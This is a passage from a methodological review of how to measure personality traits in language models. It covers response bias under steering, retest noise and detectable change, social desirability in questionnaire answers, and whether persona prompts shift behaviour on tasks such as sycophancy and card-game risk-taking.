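The 29 instruments differ in content as well as keying, so the correlation of −0.95 would be weak evidence by itself. But the positive forward–reverse correlations show the same bias within single scales. The correlation across instruments also stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 under ten ways of presenting the items, including showing earlier items, flipping the order of the options, and reading the model's probabilities instead of its written answer.

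Negation is another possible explanation, since reverse-keyed items often contain "not" and language models handle negation unreliably. When Meyer and colleagues excluded the reverse-keyed personality items that contained negation, the forward–reverse correlations changed by at most 0.08.

### An invented steered model

The following example extends the method to steering, which Meyer and colleagues did not test. Before steering, a model averages 3.4 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 2.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. After steering, it averages 4.4 and 3.4.

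| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mean | 3.4 | 4.4 | +1.0 |
| Reverse mean, before reverse-scoring | 2.6 | 3.4 | +0.8 |
| Trait estimate | 3.4 | 3.5 | +0.1 |
| Bias estimate | 0.0 | 0.9 | +0.9 |

The model now agrees more that it makes friends easily, but also that it keeps in the background. The trait estimate has barely changed, and nearly all of the change in its answers is response bias.

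What a steering team would report depends on its questionnaire. If *f* is the proportion of forward-keyed items and *r* the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the change in the ordinary score is

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Delta\hat\theta + (f - r)\,\Delta\hat b.$$

| Scale | Score before | Score after | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items only | 3.4 | 4.40 | +1.00 |
| 80% forward-keyed | 3.4 | 4.04 | +0.64 |
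| 60% forward-keyed | 3.4 | 3.68 | +0.28 |
| Balanced | 3.4 | 3.50 | +0.10 |
| Reverse-keyed items only | 3.4 | 2.60 | −0.80 |

A team using the scale with 80% forward-keyed items would report a rise of 0.64, more than six times the change in the trait estimate. The team would notice nothing unusual in the starting score, because the unsteered model has no bias and scores 3.4 on every scale.

Bias can also hide a real effect. If steering raised the trait by 0.5 points and made the model 0.5 points more inclined to disagree, the same scale would show a rise of only 0.2. Such a shift is possible, since some models in the panel leaned toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing. Steering papers could let readers check for both problems by reporting separate means for forward-scored and reverse-scored items, before and after steering.

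In measurement invariance terms, a change in *b* shifts the intercept of every item. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey answers across Europe, describes the same problem in countries where people agree more readily.

### Balanced keying as a safeguard

*Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* recounts that psychologists have long recommended reverse-keying half of the items on a scale so that a constant tendency to agree cancels out of the score. The BFI-2 does this for every trait and facet.

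Balancing a questionnaire does not remove the bias from individual answers. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* found that factor models of the items needed an added factor for the tendency to agree, as with the original BFI-2. A steering team that runs invariance tests on a balanced questionnaire should probably include this factor and compare its mean with and without steering.

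The cancellation also requires agreement to affect both kinds of item equally. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls it "too much to hope" that balanced keying would remove all variance due to agreement, partly because agreement may affect negated items differently. If steering raised answers by 0.9 on forward-keyed items but only 0.5 on reverse-keyed ones, the trait estimate would rise by 0.2 with no change in the trait.

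The ends of the scale cause a similar error in the other direction. A strongly steered model might have a forward mean of 4.7 and a reverse mean of 1.3. An extra push of 0.5 towards agreement could raise the forward mean by at most 0.3 but the reverse mean by the full 0.5, which would lower the trait estimate by at least 0.1.

Teams with unbalanced data can still use the half-difference, which gives the forward and reverse means equal weight regardless of how many items each includes. But with eight forward-keyed items, two reverse-keyed items and equal noise in each item, its standard error is 25% larger than that of the ordinary ten-item mean. This increase is worth accepting if it prevents a team from reporting 0.64 instead of 0.1.

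A questionnaire without reverse-keyed items does not allow this correction. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response options on half of the items, so that a high number means agreement on some and disagreement on others. This would take much less work than writing new items, but nobody had tested it when they proposed it. Reversing the options on every item does not help, because a high number still means the same thing on all of them.

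Scoring mistakes can look like response bias, so the calculation must use answers from before reverse-scoring. A model with forward and reverse means of 4.2 and 1.8 has no bias. But if someone has already reverse-scored the second mean to 4.2, the half-sum formula gives a bias of 1.2 and the half-difference formula gives a trait estimate of 3. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, corrected a scoring mistake in their earlier audit of 37 models on a Lithuanian workplace survey. The audit had compared the models' unreversed answers to 13 reverse-keyed items with reversed human answers. The correction changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion.

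### Differences between models and changes within one

The panel compares 56 unsteered models with one another, and its patterns may not hold when steering changes a single model. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* gives a human example. Faster people also tend to be more accurate, but when a person speeds up, their accuracy usually falls.

Steering is also meant to create the trait differences that the panel lacked. If unsteered models had a standard deviation of 0.2 in the trait and 0.5 in bias, the bias share would be 86%. If persona prompts raised the trait's standard deviation to 1.0 and left bias unchanged, the share would fall to 20%.

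Answers from different personas on a single model look more trait-like. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to 11 models, each with 30 personas, and calculated alpha within each model after reverse-scoring. Averaged across the models, alpha was between 0.79 and 0.86 for the five traits. The average for agreeableness was 0.79. That scale has five forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, so its alpha could not have exceeded about 0.35 if bias had made up 85% of the non-noise variation.

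Some of this consistency may come from the choice of personas, because Kocielnik and colleagues selected descriptions that differed in personality as well as in demographics and occupation. When they used no personas and varied only the temperature, random seed and system prompt, the average alpha for extraversion was 0.24. One model whose answers hardly varied lowered that average.

Activation steering could still change the bias. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that, on persona questions with yes-or-no answers, steering generally worked better when "Yes" expressed the target behaviour. The researchers had used equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" targets to compute the steering directions, so the examples didn't cause this difference. The effect's size varied between datasets, and there was no clear preference between options labelled A and B.

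Two later experiments found no general push towards "yes". In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added directions for individual concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, then asked it unrelated questions that it would normally answer with "no". It did not answer "yes" more often. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicated this result in a Qwen and a Llama model. The Qwen model gave noticeably more "yes" answers to only one such question, whether it had a special interest in fruits, where the rate reached 22.7%.

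Directions for concepts may behave differently from directions for personality traits, so these results don't rule out response bias in trait steering. The control is easy to run, though, and steering teams could copy it by checking, for example, that an extraversion direction doesn't make a model agree more that a triangle has four sides.

Steering could also produce response bias without pushing the model towards "yes". In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a small Gemma model with a fixed direction meant to favour correct answers. The direction instead favoured whichever answer was already likelier, even when it was wrong. On a personality questionnaire, an unsteered model might lean slightly towards "agree" on two opposing items, "Make friends easily" and "Keep in the background". If steering strengthened the likelier answer, agreement would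 rise on both. Yu and colleagues did not test rating scales, so this remains a conjecture.

Temperature zero is probably a smaller concern for the panel. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, compared sampled answers with deterministic ones. The averaged samples matched human judgements better in all ten models, but only by 0.032 on the correlation. Meyer and colleagues also found much the same relationship between keying and consistency when they used the models' probabilities.

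Kriegmair and Wulff also give evidence that models differ in more than bias. They had the models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing or how moral each word is. They then separated the ratings into judgements all the models shared, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and each model's own pattern of ratings for individual words. These individual patterns accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with gender. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other scales than from other models' ratings. These differences are stable, but it is unclear whether they affect how a model behaves in conversation.

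### Flattering answers in the trait estimate

Social desirability moves forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions, as the trait does, so the half-difference does not remove it. If flattery raises forward-keyed answers by *d* and lowers reverse-keyed answers by *d*, the formulas give

$$\hat\theta = \theta + d, \qquad \hat b = b.$$

The flattery affects only the trait estimate. In the invented example, the means might have gone from 3.4 and 2.6 to 4.2 and 1.8. The trait estimate would rise by 0.8 and the bias estimate would stay at zero, as they would if steering towards extraversion had succeeded.

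Meyer and colleagues recognise this and use it to argue that the bias in their panel is not social desirability, which would have appeared as trait variance. The argument is sound, but it also means that the 10–19% of variation they do not attribute to bias could partly reflect social desirability. If all 56 models gave equally flattering answers, the variation between them would not increase, but every model's score would still shift.

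Steering towards an unflattering trait level is a better test, because a general tendency to give flattering answers can't explain a rise in neuroticism or a fall in conscientiousness. A team can steer each trait in both directions and check that the trait estimate moves the same way, though a model could still be matching its answers to the words in a persona prompt.

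## Repeating the same questionnaire on the same model

A before-and-after comparison has to allow for the ordinary variation in a model's scores. If an unsteered model scores 3.4 on extraversion in one run and 3.9 in the next, a score of 4.2 after steering is weak evidence of an effect. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected over two million answers to measure this variation and find out what affects it (*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, AAAI 2026).

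### Reordered items, paraphrases and personas

The team lists 29 models. Most are open-weight, with between 1 billion and 671 billion parameters, and two are Claude models of undisclosed size. The questionnaires were the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulation, narcissism and callousness. In the basic experiment, a model answered the items one at a time in a single conversation, and the team repeated this with the items in 250 random orders. The temperature was zero, so the order was nearly the only thing that could change the answers. The team then calculated the standard deviation of each item's answers across the runs.

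| Comparison | Variability of answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models against smaller ones | Lower | < 0.001 |
| Paraphrased items against reordered ones, 4 models above 50B | Higher | < 0.01 |
| The same, 19 models below 50B | No clear change | 0.244 |
| Earlier items kept in context, 4 models above 50B | Lower | < 0.001 |
| The same, 19 models below 50B | Higher | < 0.001 |
| Reasoning before answering | Higher | < 0.01 |
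| Items adapted for language models | No clear change | 0.286 |

Tosato and colleagues report these effects mostly as directions and p-values. Their graphs suggest that conversation history mattered most, since the axis for the change in standard deviation goes up to 0.8 points for history but only to about 0.2 for paraphrasing. The results for large models come from four models. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on four differences can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so the team must have counted individual questions as observations. The pattern is therefore consistent across questions in those four models but may not hold for other large models.

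When models reasoned before answering, their answers varied more between runs, yet most models assigned a higher probability to the answer they gave. A model might justify a 2 in one run and a 4 in another, and each time the answer that fits the justification becomes almost certain. A steering team that measures noise by recording the probability of each option in a single run would miss this variation.

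The abstract of *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025) states that misaligned personas were more variable than the ordinary assistant, but the appendix to the extended version shows this for only one of the two clinical personas. A persona based on schizophrenia raised variability, while an antisocial one had no clear effect (p = 0.260). Buddhist monk and teacher personas both lowered it. Steering may also change variability, so a steering team should estimate it separately with and without steering.

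### What a standard deviation of 0.3 refers to

According to the paper's abstract, even models above 400 billion parameters have standard deviations over 0.3 on five-point scales. This figure must refer to answers to individual questions rather than to trait scores, because the paper defines no other standard deviation.

A standard deviation of 0.3 is modest for a single item. A model that answers 4 in 90% of runs and 5 in the rest has this standard deviation. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the mean could appear as sudden shifts in behaviour. In this example, every 5 is three standard deviations above the mean of 4.1, but only one point above the usual answer.

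A trait score averages several items, so it usually varies less. If each of *k* items has standard deviation *s*, and their deviations correlate at *r* on average across runs, the standard deviation of the scale mean is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}.$$

The Big Five Inventory has eight extraversion items. If each item has a standard deviation of *s* = 0.3, the scale mean has a standard deviation of 0.11 when the items vary independently and 0.30 when they are perfectly correlated.

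*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) reports how much whole trait scores vary between runs. Three OpenAI models each answered the same 44-item questionnaire 20 times, with fixed wording and no steering. The standard deviations were 0.11 to 0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.25 to 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.16 to 0.37 for GPT-5. These models are no longer current, but the results show that an error of 0.3 is realistic for a trait score as well as for an item.

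Sakai and colleagues call the scores highly consistent by comparison with human standard deviations of 0.66 to 0.90. Those figures measure how much people differ from one another, not how much one respondent's scores vary when the questionnaire is repeated.

### The smallest detectable change

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is the standard deviation of the scores that one respondent would get over many repetitions of a test. Psychologists can rarely test a person twenty times, so they usually estimate the SEM from the test's reliability. A researcher studying a language model can rerun the questionnaire instead.

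A difference between two scores contains the error of both, so its standard deviation is √2 times the SEM. If steering does nothing, 95% of differences should fall within 1.96 of those standard deviations. This limit is the smallest detectable change (SDC):

$$\text{SDC} = 1.96\,\sqrt{2}\,\text{SEM}.$$

With an SEM of 0.3, the limit is 0.83 points. The rise from 3.4 to 4.2 in the invented example at the start would fall just short of this limit if each score came from a single run. Averaging *n* independent runs in each condition divides the limit by √*n*, so ten runs per condition lower it to 0.26 points.

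The table applies the formula to the standard deviations that Sakai and colleagues reported.

| Trait | GPT-4o, SEM | GPT-4o, SDC for one run | GPT-5, SEM | GPT-5, SDC for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Extraversion | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1.03 |
| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Neuroticism | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

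A team that used one threshold for every trait would be too strict on GPT-5's conscientiousness and too lenient on its extraversion. If steering changes the noise, the limit becomes

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_b^2}{n_b}+\frac{s_a^2}{n_a}},$$

where the subscripts stand for before and after, *s* is the standard deviation across runs and *n* the number of runs.

Strong persona prompts change scores by well over the single-run limit. The extraversion prompt in *Memory Inception* raised Llama's score by 1.9 points, more than twice the limit for an SEM of 0.3. Activation steering raised it by 0.1 on the same questionnaire. With that SEM, a team would need about 70 runs in each condition to distinguish that gain from noise.

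If the true change equals the rule's limit, the measured change will exceed that limit only about half the time. With ten runs per condition, the true change has to be about 0.38 for a team to detect it 80% of the time. The rule also allows a 5% false alarm rate for each trait. A team that checks four untargeted traits therefore has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors, so it should use a stricter limit for those traits.

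### Why one wording is not enough

Repeating one prompt measures only how much the answers vary when the prompt stays fixed. At temperature zero with a fixed item order, a model may give identical answers every time. The estimated error is then zero, so any difference, however small, would look detectable.

Repeating the same questionnaire misses an important source of variation, the wording of the items. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models several versions of the same personality scales. The models' scores varied more on retesting than people's did, and the models answered inconsistently across versions of the items.

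Part of this problem disappears when a team uses the same wording before and after steering. If one phrasing adds 0.4 to every score, it adds 0.4 on both sides and the difference stays the same. What remains is the possibility that steering has a larger effect under one wording than under another. Let σ_r be the standard deviation between runs and σ_e the standard deviation of the steering effect between wordings. If a team spreads *n* runs per condition evenly over *m* wordings, the limit is

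$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_r^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{m}}.$$

Suppose σ_r is 0.3 and σ_e is 0.2.

| Runs per condition | Wordings | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.29 |

Ten runs with ten wordings give a lower limit than a thousand runs with one wording. A team can leave out the second term if it claims only that steering works with one exact prompt.

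### Profiles that identify a model

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, found much more stability. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven questionnaires (157 items in total) on the Big Five, moral values, attitudes to social dominance and other topics. Each model completed the set five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every item in a separate request.

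The team trained classifiers on four of the five repetitions and asked them to identify the model behind each profile in the fifth. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifiers were right 81–83% of the time from the answers alone, and about 84% when they also used which items a model had left unanswered. They were still right up to 78% of the time when trained on English profiles and tested on Chinese ones, and up to 73% in the other direction. Correlations between repetitions were also high for most models.

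These results are compatible with the instability that Tosato and colleagues found. Shao and colleagues measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between items with the noise between repetitions. Suppose a model's average answers to different items have a standard deviation of 1, and each answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation is then

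$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+0.3^2} = 0.92.$$

A model can have an item-level standard deviation of 0.3 and still have excellent reliability. The reliability measure used is also unaffected by uniform shifts. If every answer rose by half a point in one repetition, the correlation would stay the same, but a steering team would see a half-point rise on any scale with only forward-keyed items.

Identification also uses the pattern across 157 answers. A model might stand out because of a few unusual answers about social dominance, even if its extraversion score matches the other models' scores. This may help explain why Zierahn and colleagues could attribute only 3% of the variance in Big Five scores to differences between models. They also tested 244 models, which are much harder to tell apart than nine.

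The profiles were less stable when the language changed. In Chinese, the models tended to score higher on extraversion and lower on agreeableness, emotional stability and openness. A second, similar set of instructions also shifted some answers, though less for the two GPT-5.4 models than for others. The team tested those instructions about two months after the first set, so updates to the hosted models may have caused part of the difference. Researchers who steer a hosted model can avoid this problem by alternating steered and unsteered runs.

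Unanswered items can also make scores hard to compare. The instructions allowed "N/A" when an item had no stable equivalent for an AI, and the team coded an item as unanswered after five failed attempts. Items went unanswered 13% of the time overall and 25% of the time on the Big Five extraversion scale. Each scale score was the mean of the remaining items. If an unsteered model skips "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" and a persona-prompted one answers it, their scores cover different items. Researchers should compare only the items answered in both conditions and report how many they dropped.

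A model can answer a questionnaire consistently even when its persona is not stable. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with strong personas rated themselves almost the same at the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, with a mean change of +0.20. Observer ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the format of the persona prompt. Researchers testing a steered model would miss a decline like this if they only repeated the questionnaire.

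A model can also be consistent by giving the same kind of answer regardless of the question. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) applied checks for this from clinical personality tests to models' confidence in their own answers. One Qwen model kept its answer on 97% of the questions it had got wrong.

### When a model recognises the test

Averaging over many runs reduces random noise but doesn't remove social desirability bias. When Salecha and colleagues put more questions in each batch, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Chance can't explain this drop of 0.85, because it exceeds the single-run limit for an SEM of 0.3 and the team averaged 30 trials. A statistically detectable change can therefore occur without steering.

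The team linked the shift to recognition of the test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey over 90% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%. Models that identified the survey less often tended to show less bias, but this is only a correlation, because the models differ in many other ways. A second experiment gives better evidence. Announcing a Big Five survey in the prompt made answers more flattering even with one question per batch, by about as much as asking five questions together did. Paraphrasing the items, reordering them and changing the temperature made little difference.

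Tosato and colleagues could not have detected this kind of shift with their 250 item orders, because their instructions always announced a "psychological evaluation". Any effect of the announcement was present in every run, so it did not add to the standard deviation.

A persona prompt could have the same effect as an announcement. "You are an extremely extraverted person" mentions a personality trait, so it may make it easier for the model to recognise the items that follow as a test. If the unsteered condition has no such prompt, part of the rise in extraversion may come from the model recognising the test. A better baseline would be a prompt of similar length that mentions personality without specifying a level of any trait. Batch size should also be the same in both conditions.

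### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Okada and colleagues tried to remove the flattering option. They asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the desirability of 100 personality statements from 1 to 9, and checked the method on 100 adjectives, where the models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ones. After dropping two statements about voting, they used an optimisation program to select 30 pairs in which the statements describe different traits but are as close as possible in desirability. The largest gap was 0.18. For example, "Make friends easily" is paired with "Get chores done right away", and both are rated 8.07.

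The respondent indicates which statement is more accurate, and by how much, on a seven-point scale. This format is called graded forced choice. Simply counting how often a model prefers each trait's statements would create a problem, because every point gained by one trait is a point lost by another. Steering that raised only extraversion would appear to lower the other traits. Okada and colleagues avoided this by estimating the traits from a model in which the answer depends on

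$$\eta = \frac{a_R\theta_R - a_L\theta_L}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Here θ_R and θ_L are the levels of the traits that the right and left statements measure. Each *a* is a statement's sensitivity to its trait, which is negative for reverse-keyed statements. A higher η means a stronger preference for the right statement.

The nine models answered the same 60 statements as each of the 50 personas, in both the forced-choice format and an ordinary rating format. They completed each format once under the honest instructions and once under the good-impression ones. To measure the effect of the instructions, the researchers divided the average shift between them by the standard deviation of the shifts across personas. The effect was large for most models on ordinary ratings. It was smaller for every model with forced choice, and often near zero, though a few models still shifted noticeably.

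Forced choice recovered the intended personas less accurately than ratings did. Correlations between estimated and intended trait levels were generally lower, although most were above 0.50. One reason may be that the forced-choice version collects 30 answers and the rating version 60.

The design of the pairs probably also contributes to the small shifts under forced choice. In each of the 30 pairs, the statements indicate either the desirable ends of their traits or the undesirable ends. If a model moves equally far towards the desirable end on all five traits, and the statements are equally sensitive, the two terms in η change by the same amount and the answer stays the same. This removes the effect of uniform flattery, but it would also hide a real and equal improvement on all five traits.

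The scoring also assumes measurement invariance. The team fitted a single set of statement parameters to all nine models and both instructions, so any change in how a statement relates to the trait under the good-impression instruction would appear as a change in the trait itself. Anyone who uses this questionnaire on steered models would need to test whether the parameters stay the same with and without steering.

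### Steering with and against flattery

On an ordinary rating scale, social desirability exaggerates some steering effects and hides others. Suppose steering changes extraversion by Δ in the intended direction and, as a side effect, makes the answers more flattering by *f*. Steering upwards then changes the score by *U* = Δ + *f*, and steering downwards changes it by *D* = −Δ + *f*. A team that tries both can separate the two parts:

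$$\Delta = \frac{U-D}{2}, \qquad f = \frac{U+D}{2}.$$

If the score rises by 0.8 when the model is steered up and falls by 0.4 when it is steered down, the trait effect is 0.6 and the flattery effect, *f*, is 0.2. For neuroticism, *f* is negative because the flattering answer is a low score. The calculation assumes that steering is equally strong in both directions and affects flattery equally in both. Neither assumption is certain, since a prompt asking for an unpleasant character may make flattering answers less likely.

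The ends of the scale can also make a change easier to detect in one direction than the other. In Sakai and colleagues' data, unsteered GPT-5 already averaged 4.69 on openness, so even the maximum score of 5 would be a rise of only 0.31, below the single-run limit of 0.47. Steering downwards leaves far more room, so it is often better to look for an effect in the undesirable direction.

Forced choice suits steering that targets one trait, in either direction. Twelve of the 30 pairs include an extraversion statement, five forward-keyed and seven reverse-keyed. A more extraverted model should lean more towards the forward-keyed statements and away from the reverse-keyed ones, even though the two statements in each pair are equally desirable. However, the desirability ratings are for adults in general. A prompt that casts the model as a salesperson could make "Make friends easily" more desirable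 than "Get chores done right away", and the pair would no longer be matched. The team could check this by collecting new ratings for that role.

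## Persona prompts, questionnaire answers and behaviour in tasks

A questionnaire score can be repeatable and free of response bias but still poorly predict what a model does when someone asks it for advice. Giving the steered model a task tests this directly. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) did this with two personas in *The Personality Illusion*. The persona prompts reliably changed the models' questionnaire answers but hardly changed their behaviour in the tasks.

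### Two personas and two tasks

The agreeableness persona used adjectives such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate". The other persona used adjectives such as "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented" to target self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The team took three prompt styles from earlier studies and used three sets of adjectives with each. One style began "You are a character who is". In another, the team asked the model to match a self-description beginning "I'm". In the most forceful, they told it to adopt an identity and stay in strict accordance with it. The baseline system prompt was either empty, "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions".

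The study gave the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire to twelve instruction-tuned models. Six were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger six included Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Newer models have replaced all of these.

To measure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, the team asked the model for a yes-or-no answer to a moral dilemma. They then presented the same dilemma with a user who favoured the opposite answer, and counted how often the model switched. In the human studies the team reviewed, agreeable people conformed more, so the agreeableness persona should make the model switch more often.

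The risk-taking test was a version of the Columbia Card Task. The model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earned points, while a bad card lost points and ended the game. People with strong self-regulation tend to take fewer risks, so the self-regulation persona should turn over fewer cards.

The team chose these tasks because they had given the most puzzling results without personas. Only about 24% of the links between all the traits and tasks tested without personas were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

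### Large effects on answers, small effects on behaviour

The team did not measure the persona effect as a change in mean scores. They used logistic regression to test how well a score predicts whether a run had a persona prompt:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta z + \text{controls}.$$

Here *p* is the probability that the run had the persona and *z* is the score in standard deviations. A coefficient β of 3.95 means each extra standard deviation of agreeableness multiplies the odds of a persona by about 52, while a coefficient of 0.03 multiplies them by 1.03.

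| Persona | Score used as predictor | Coefficient, range over three prompt styles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulation | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulation | Self-reported conscientiousness | 4.2 to 4.8 |
| Self-regulation | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The link with sycophancy was significant for some prompt styles and not for others. The link with risk-taking was never significant.

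These coefficients describe how cleanly a score separates persona runs from baseline runs, so they are not points on a questionnaire. For two equally large groups with normally distributed scores and equal spread, a coefficient β corresponds to a gap of *d* standard deviations, where

$$\beta = d\sqrt{1 + d^2/4}.$$

If we ignore the other variables in the regressions, 3.95 corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 standard deviations in self-reported agreeableness, and 0.32 to a gap of about 0.3 in sycophancy. The largest effect on sycophancy was therefore roughly an eighth of the effect on self-reported agreeableness. But if a model's answers hardly vary, 2.5 standard deviations may be only half a point on the scale.

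The self-regulation persona appears to have raised conscientiousness more than the trait it targeted. This is unsurprising, because two of the adjectives in the prompts, "disciplined" and "organized", are ordinary descriptions of a conscientious person. The team also reports that the persona lowered agreeableness and openness. Those changes are less certain, because the regression included all six trait scores, so each coefficient describes one trait with the other five held fixed. Agreeableness could have a negative coefficient even if its score rose, as long as it rose less than the other scores would predict. Comparing mean scores with and without the persona would be a simpler way to test these changes and the apparent rise in conscientiousness.

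### Should an agreeable model give in?

The main objection to this study is that broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people. A trait summarises behaviour over many situations, and Kocielnik and colleagues note that its correlation with any one behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. So weak links between traits and tasks in unsteered models are unsurprising.

The objection explains the persona result less well. With a correlation of 0.20, raising a trait by 2.5 standard deviations should change behaviour by about 0.5 standard deviations, which is more than the largest effect on sycophancy. The comparison is rough because the spread of scores between model runs differs from the spread between people.

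It is also unclear whether these personas should have changed these behaviours. A compassionate character can hold firm on a moral question, and the agreeableness prompts contain nothing about giving in. The card task has a similar problem, because its prompt included an instruction to maximise points. A disciplined player would work out the best number of cards, which might be more than the unsteered model turns over.

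In a later version of the game, which Kocielnik and colleagues used, a loss card wipes out the round's gains and adds a penalty. With one loss card among the 32, a gain of *g* per card and a penalty of *L*, choosing *k* cards has an expected value of

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{32}\right)gk - \frac{k}{32}L.$$

If each card earns 15 points and the penalty is 75, the best choice is to turn over 13 or 14 cards when there is one loss card, 7 when there are two, and 4 when there are three. A model that turns over only five cards when there is one loss card is being cautious but not pursuing its goal very well.

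*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by testing its tasks on people first. The team wrote short scenarios, each aimed at one facet of a Big Five trait, in which the respondent picks a number from 0 to 99 and then explains the choice. A model judge scored each response from 1 to 5. The team kept 11 scenarios in which people's behaviour correlated with their questionnaire score for the same facet. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54, in samples of 47 or 94 people. They are probably somewhat inflated, because the team rewrote and retested scenarios that had failed.

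The team then gave 14 models personas with a target score of 4 or 2 on a trait. Averaged over the models, questionnaire scores missed the target by 0.44 points and behavioural scores by 0.59. Behavioural scores missed by more than questionnaire scores in 12 of the 14 models. The difference was large for DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.12 on the questionnaire against 0.55 in behaviour) and negligible for GPT-4o (0.48 against 0.49).

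These results are more favourable to persona prompts than those of Han and colleagues. If a model's behavioural score stayed at any fixed value between 2 and 4, it would miss the two targets by exactly one point on average. All 14 models missed by less, so the prompts did change behaviour. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, since each trait had only two or three scenarios. Persona prompts therefore seem to affect behaviour when the tasks suit the traits, though usually less than they affect self-reports.

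### Asking about the behaviour itself

In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues followed *The Personality Illusion* with an experiment to answer the objection about broad traits. They compared the Big Five with the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts a specific act from a person's intention to do it. Intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, social pressure, and how much control they feel they have. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

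The items name the task and a policy for doing it. For the card task, one item begins "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", and a second version of the questionnaire replaces this policy with a gain-seeking one. For the sycophancy task, the two policies are judging independently and deferring to the user when uncertain.

The other two tasks tested honesty and implicit bias. To measure honesty, the team asked the model factual questions and compared its confidence before and after it reviewed its answer. To test for implicit bias, they asked it to sort words, such as "peace" and "violence", between two social groups.

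The team tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, in two designs. In the same-conversation design, a model filled in the questionnaire and then did the task with its answers still in the context, but without being told to be consistent. In the separate-conversation design, the questionnaire and the task were independent requests with the same temperature, random seed and system prompt. The 27 combinations of these settings, each run with two policies, gave 54 pairs of scores for each model and task. The team scored behaviour by how closely it followed the policy named in the questionnaire.

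The table shows the average correlation within models between self-report and behaviour. The self-report measure is attitude for the honesty task and intention for the other tasks. The last column uses 30 personas instead of the different settings.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
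| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Even in the same conversation, the best trait for each of the first three tasks reached only 0.06 or 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The comparison favours the new questionnaire, which names the behaviour the team later measured. This was by design, because the researchers were testing whether specific questions work better.

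The models also varied widely around these averages. For honesty in separate conversations, three models had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven had 0.15 or less. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation when the conversations were separate. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Even the high correlations don't mean that small differences in stated intention predict small differences in behaviour. Half of each model's pairs concern one policy and half the other, so a correlation can arise just because the model both prefers one policy and follows it better. Suppose the two halves differ by *D_x* standard deviations in self-report and *D_y* in behaviour, and the two measures are unrelated within each half. The overall correlation is then

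$$\frac{D_xD_y}{\sqrt{(D_x^2+4)(D_y^2+4)}}.$$

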